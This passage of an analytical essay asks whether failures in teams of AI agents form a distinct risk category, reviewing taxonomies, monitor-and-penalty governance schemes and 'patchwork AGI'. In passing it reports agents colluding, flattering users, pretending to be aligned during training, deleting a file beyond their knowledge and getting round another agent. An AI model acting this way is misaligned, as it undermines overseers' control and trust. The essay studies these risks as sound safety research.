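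Limits that are lost when agents delegate tasks are harder to classify, because each handoff may be only slightly unreliable. Suppose a rule has to survive ten handoffs and each one preserves it 99% of the time. A developer who tested one handoff 50 times would have about a 61% chance of seeing no failure, yet the rule would fail to reach the last agent about 10% of the time. Testing the last agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it obeys the rule whenever it receives it. The developer can send the original rule to every agent or build it into the agents' permissions, but has to know which agents the rule has to reach.

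Variation between runs fails all three tests. It occurs in a single model, a developer can measure it by repeating a question, and averaging answers or improving the model reduces it.

### Where existing classifications put it

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put failures among agents under malfunctions, with other reliability problems such as invented facts and tool-use errors, so a team of agents that fragments is not a systemic risk by their definition. They cautioned that evidence from deployed systems was limited, but they wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face.

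Hammond and colleagues classify the risks from interaction between AI agents separately, leaving out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way in a single AI system. They distinguish three kinds of failure by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market.

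The retailer's problem is conflict in this sense, and the failure to combine information is mostly miscoordination. The loss of limits during delegation does not clearly fit any category. The closest match is the spread of errors through a network, which Hammond and colleagues give as an example under one of seven factors that make failures more likely. Variation between runs is outside their scope.

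*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* covers wider networks that can include people and organisations as well as AI. It builds hypothetical scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system and looks for harmful patterns in them. Several of these patterns involve agents acting too much alike, such as trading agents that all move together or that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The paper's classification of these patterns therefore supports the idea that interaction creates its own risks, but much of it concerns nearly the opposite of fragmentation.

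The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues sorts systems by who can govern them. In the simplest case, one organisation controls every agent. In a federated system, several organisations agree on common rules, and in an open environment no central authority exists. In the last two settings, some failures are beyond any single organisation's control. The examples of fragmentation at the shop and the retailer all belong to the simplest case, where one organisation can change the whole system.

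The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and requires that the risk significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company could therefore build a fragile system by connecting hundreds of agents running on a smaller model without triggering these particular rules.

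Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, how a risk is classified depends heavily on where people draw the boundary of a system. They distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A mistake is harm that an AI system causes without realising it, such as overloading a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A structural risk is harm that arises from interactions, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

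Suppose a blackout happened because a maintenance agent had information about the power line that the agent running the grid lacked. If the two agents count as one system, the blackout is a mistake that the system's owner can prevent by changing its controls. If they count as two systems, the same blackout looks more like a structural risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, but acknowledges that no single classification is best and that risks from several agents can cut across its categories.

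### A horizon beyond which fixing agents no longer helps

The boldest argument for a separate category is that interacting agents can reach a point where correcting them one at a time stops working. Bisconti and colleagues call this point the Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon. A group's behaviour becomes unstable beyond it, even if every model in the group remains aligned.

They propose that three things determine where the horizon lies, and suggest ways to measure each:

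- The pattern of connections among agents. One measure is how long an error takes to reach half of them.
- The difficulty of following their reasoning, measured by the share of outputs whose rationale nobody can reconstruct from the logs.
- The drift of their goals, measured by comparing what the agents were set up to do with what they do after interacting for a long time.

In systems of two to five agents, Bisconti and colleagues expect local problems, such as agents gradually starting to use the same word in different senses. In systems of dozens or hundreds, they expect planners, executors and checkers to develop inconsistent ideas of the task. They place the horizon at the point where agents are densely connected, their reasoning is hard to follow and their goals diverge.

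This is a hypothesis about where to look, which Bisconti and colleagues call conceptual and preliminary. They do not say what values of these measures would mark the horizon, and they leave the experiments to later work. Their list of problems in small groups also includes flattering users and pretending to be aligned during training. Researchers can find both in a single model, so neither meets the paper's own definition of an emergent risk.

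De Marzo and colleagues' conformity experiments come closest to showing a real threshold. Some of their groups kept a position that their members disfavoured, and changing one agent's answer would not have shifted the group. But every agent in a group ran on the same model, so retraining that model to follow the majority less could have corrected all of them at once. Even when a group is past the point where correcting one agent would help, correcting the shared model may still work. These groups also failed by agreeing, so they are not evidence of a threshold for fragmentation.

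Largely the same researchers propose a remedy. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that agents that seem aligned alone can drift into collusion when they interact repeatedly. They would place a "governance graph" around the agents, a public set of rules that specifies what each agent may do and what happens if it breaks a rule. A monitor reads the agents' actions and messages, and a controller imposes penalties such as fines or suspension. The penalty changes what an agent gains from an action:

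new payoff = old payoff − penalty

Pierucci and colleagues show that when the penalty for breaking the rules is larger than any possible gain, no agent can profit by breaking them on its own. For example, if an agent gains 5 points by breaking a rule and then loses 6 as a penalty, it does better by complying. The result assumes that the penalty follows every violation. If the monitor caught only half of them, a 6-point penalty would take away only 3 points per violation on average, and the penalty would have to be more than 10 points to deter the agent.

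Penalties suit agents that know a rule and gain by breaking it. The shop's cost-cutter did not know about the condition on the old version, so a fine would have come only after the deletion. Publishing the condition to every agent might have prevented the deletion, but that part of the remedy works by sharing information. Pierucci and colleagues think technical fixes, such as common message standards and better error handling, can address miscoordination. They think conflict and collusion need institutions because those failures come from agents successfully pursuing their own interests. Their strongest argument for a separate category therefore fits the retailer's problem better than the shop's.

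### Abilities that only the group has

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper, starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) first appears in a network of agents. In its example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent asks a second to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends with code, then combines the results.

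Tomašev and colleagues call the full-scale version "patchwork AGI" and think economics could favour it, since a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks. It might arrive at no clear moment. A developer who tested each agent for dangerous abilities could find none even if the group had some, so they suggest tracking which tasks groups can solve that their members cannot. They propose four layers of protection: markets with rules for how agents deal with one another, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The markets would be separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and people would check outputs before they took effect.

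This is a good argument that tests of single agents can miss something important, but in this case they miss a group that works together too well. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to coordinate more easily than people, because copies of one model have less reason to disagree and one coordinator can in principle deal with every agent directly. Their argument concerns large future networks, and it supports a category for group behaviour in general, in which fragmentation would be only one part.

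### Does alignment carry over from the parts to the whole?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment "does not compose". Even if developers align each agent, they still have to show that the group is aligned, and then that the group remains safe among people and institutions. Großmann reasons that if a model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If developers need a separate guarantee for the group, the guarantees for the individual models do not extend to it.

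Großmann cites Shen and colleagues' AI organisations and the conformity experiments, along with work in which agents shared a goal but private messages led some of them to pursue conflicting goals, and work in which changing only the order of the agents changed the group's decision. Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment differently and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. They therefore show that today's safety training does not reliably protect a group, which is weaker than showing that alignment itself fails to carry over from individual agents to the group.

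The general claim does not need perfect agents, though, because one counterexample is enough to show that a guarantee can fail. The driving models provide one if being aligned means following the local rules a model was taught. The counterexample does not show that every guarantee fails. If no agent ever deletes a file outside one folder, the team never does either. But if a power station must always have at least one of two supplies running, the team can break that rule even when each agent switches off only one supply.

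Thus, if every agent keeps to a limit on what any one agent may do, the whole system does too, but the same isn't true of limits on combinations of actions. A developer can test limits on individual agents one agent at a time, but has to test limits on combinations on the assembled system. Großmann's conclusion that alignment has to be re-established at every level is right for limits on combinations but too strong for limits on individual agents.

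### The case against

Better models may remove much of the problem. Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect less miscoordination as agents become better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, while conflict and collusion could get worse. The upgrade to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethical gap between teams and single agents in two of three settings. If improving the parts is enough to fix the failure, it does not pass the remedy test. But later Claude models again had large gaps on some tasks, so developers cannot count on the next model to solve the problem.

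Many cases also look like poor capability or poor instructions. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues write that most of the risks organisations currently face from agents stem from insufficient capability. But they are contrasting this with deliberate deception, and they also describe interactions as creating kinds of failure that single agents cannot have. Fragmentation can also be seen as simply bad management, since the retailer gave its agents incompatible targets and the shop's manager wrote incomplete instructions.

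That description is accurate but not very informative. Somebody designed every system, so an investigator can always trace a failure to a design decision. Großmann makes a similar complaint about "misalignment", which can explain any bad outcome if people work out what was intended only afterwards. It is more useful to ask what a developer could have found beforehand. In the retailer's case, a developer might have found the problem by reading the two instructions together, but not by reading each one separately.

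A third objection is that engineers already know how to deal with failures of interaction. Shah and colleagues expect standard practices such as testing to make severe harm from AI mistakes much less likely, as they have for human mistakes. They also recommend automatic checks on an AI's actions, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Most of these measures would have helped the shop.

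This objection shows only that the category is old. Engineers treat accidents caused by interactions between components separately because making the components more reliable does not prevent them, which is the point of the remedy test. Shah and colleagues' prediction is also about mistakes by an AI system. They set structural risks aside because these often need tailor-made solutions or new institutions. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody knows how far earlier research on conventional multi-agent software applies to agents built on language models.

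The shortage of real cases is a better reason for caution. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. It uses the term for harms from replacing human operators with imperfect agents on a large scale, which overlap only partly with fragmentation. The paper also appeared before the Hugging Face attack, but that attack showed agents working together more than it showed fragmentation.

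### A verdict for each kind of failure

The four kinds of failure do not share a cause or a remedy, so fragmentation as a whole is not one category of risk, though some of its forms need separate treatment.

Conflict between goals is a different risk from unreliability or misalignment in a single agent. Hammond and colleagues already have a category that fits it, so it is not a new discovery. Better models are less likely to help with this problem than with others, because a more capable stock agent would also be better at getting round the cash agent. Developers should check for conflicts when they assign goals, before any agent starts work.

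A failure to combine information is an ordinary reliability problem if one agent had everything it needed and missed the connection, but a separate problem if the system's design kept the information split between agents. Better models should make the first kind of failure rarer, so a growing share of the remaining failures may come from the design. A developer can tell the two apart by giving one capable agent all the information and checking whether it still makes the mistake.

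The loss of limits during delegation has the best claim to being a separate category, because it can happen even when every agent passes its tests, and the main classifications have no clear place for it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), for example, has a separate class for risks among agents, covering collusion, spreading errors, leaked information and agents working at cross-purposes, but it does not name lost limits. The claim is strongest for limits that a user has stated, because an agent that isn't told them can't be sure of guessing them. It is weaker for unwritten ethical limits, which a better model may infer from its own small part of the job.

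Variation between runs does not belong in a separate category because it is a property of a model, and developers can measure it before they put the model in a team. They then need to test the team, since only that can show whether copies that share a job have settled the same question differently.
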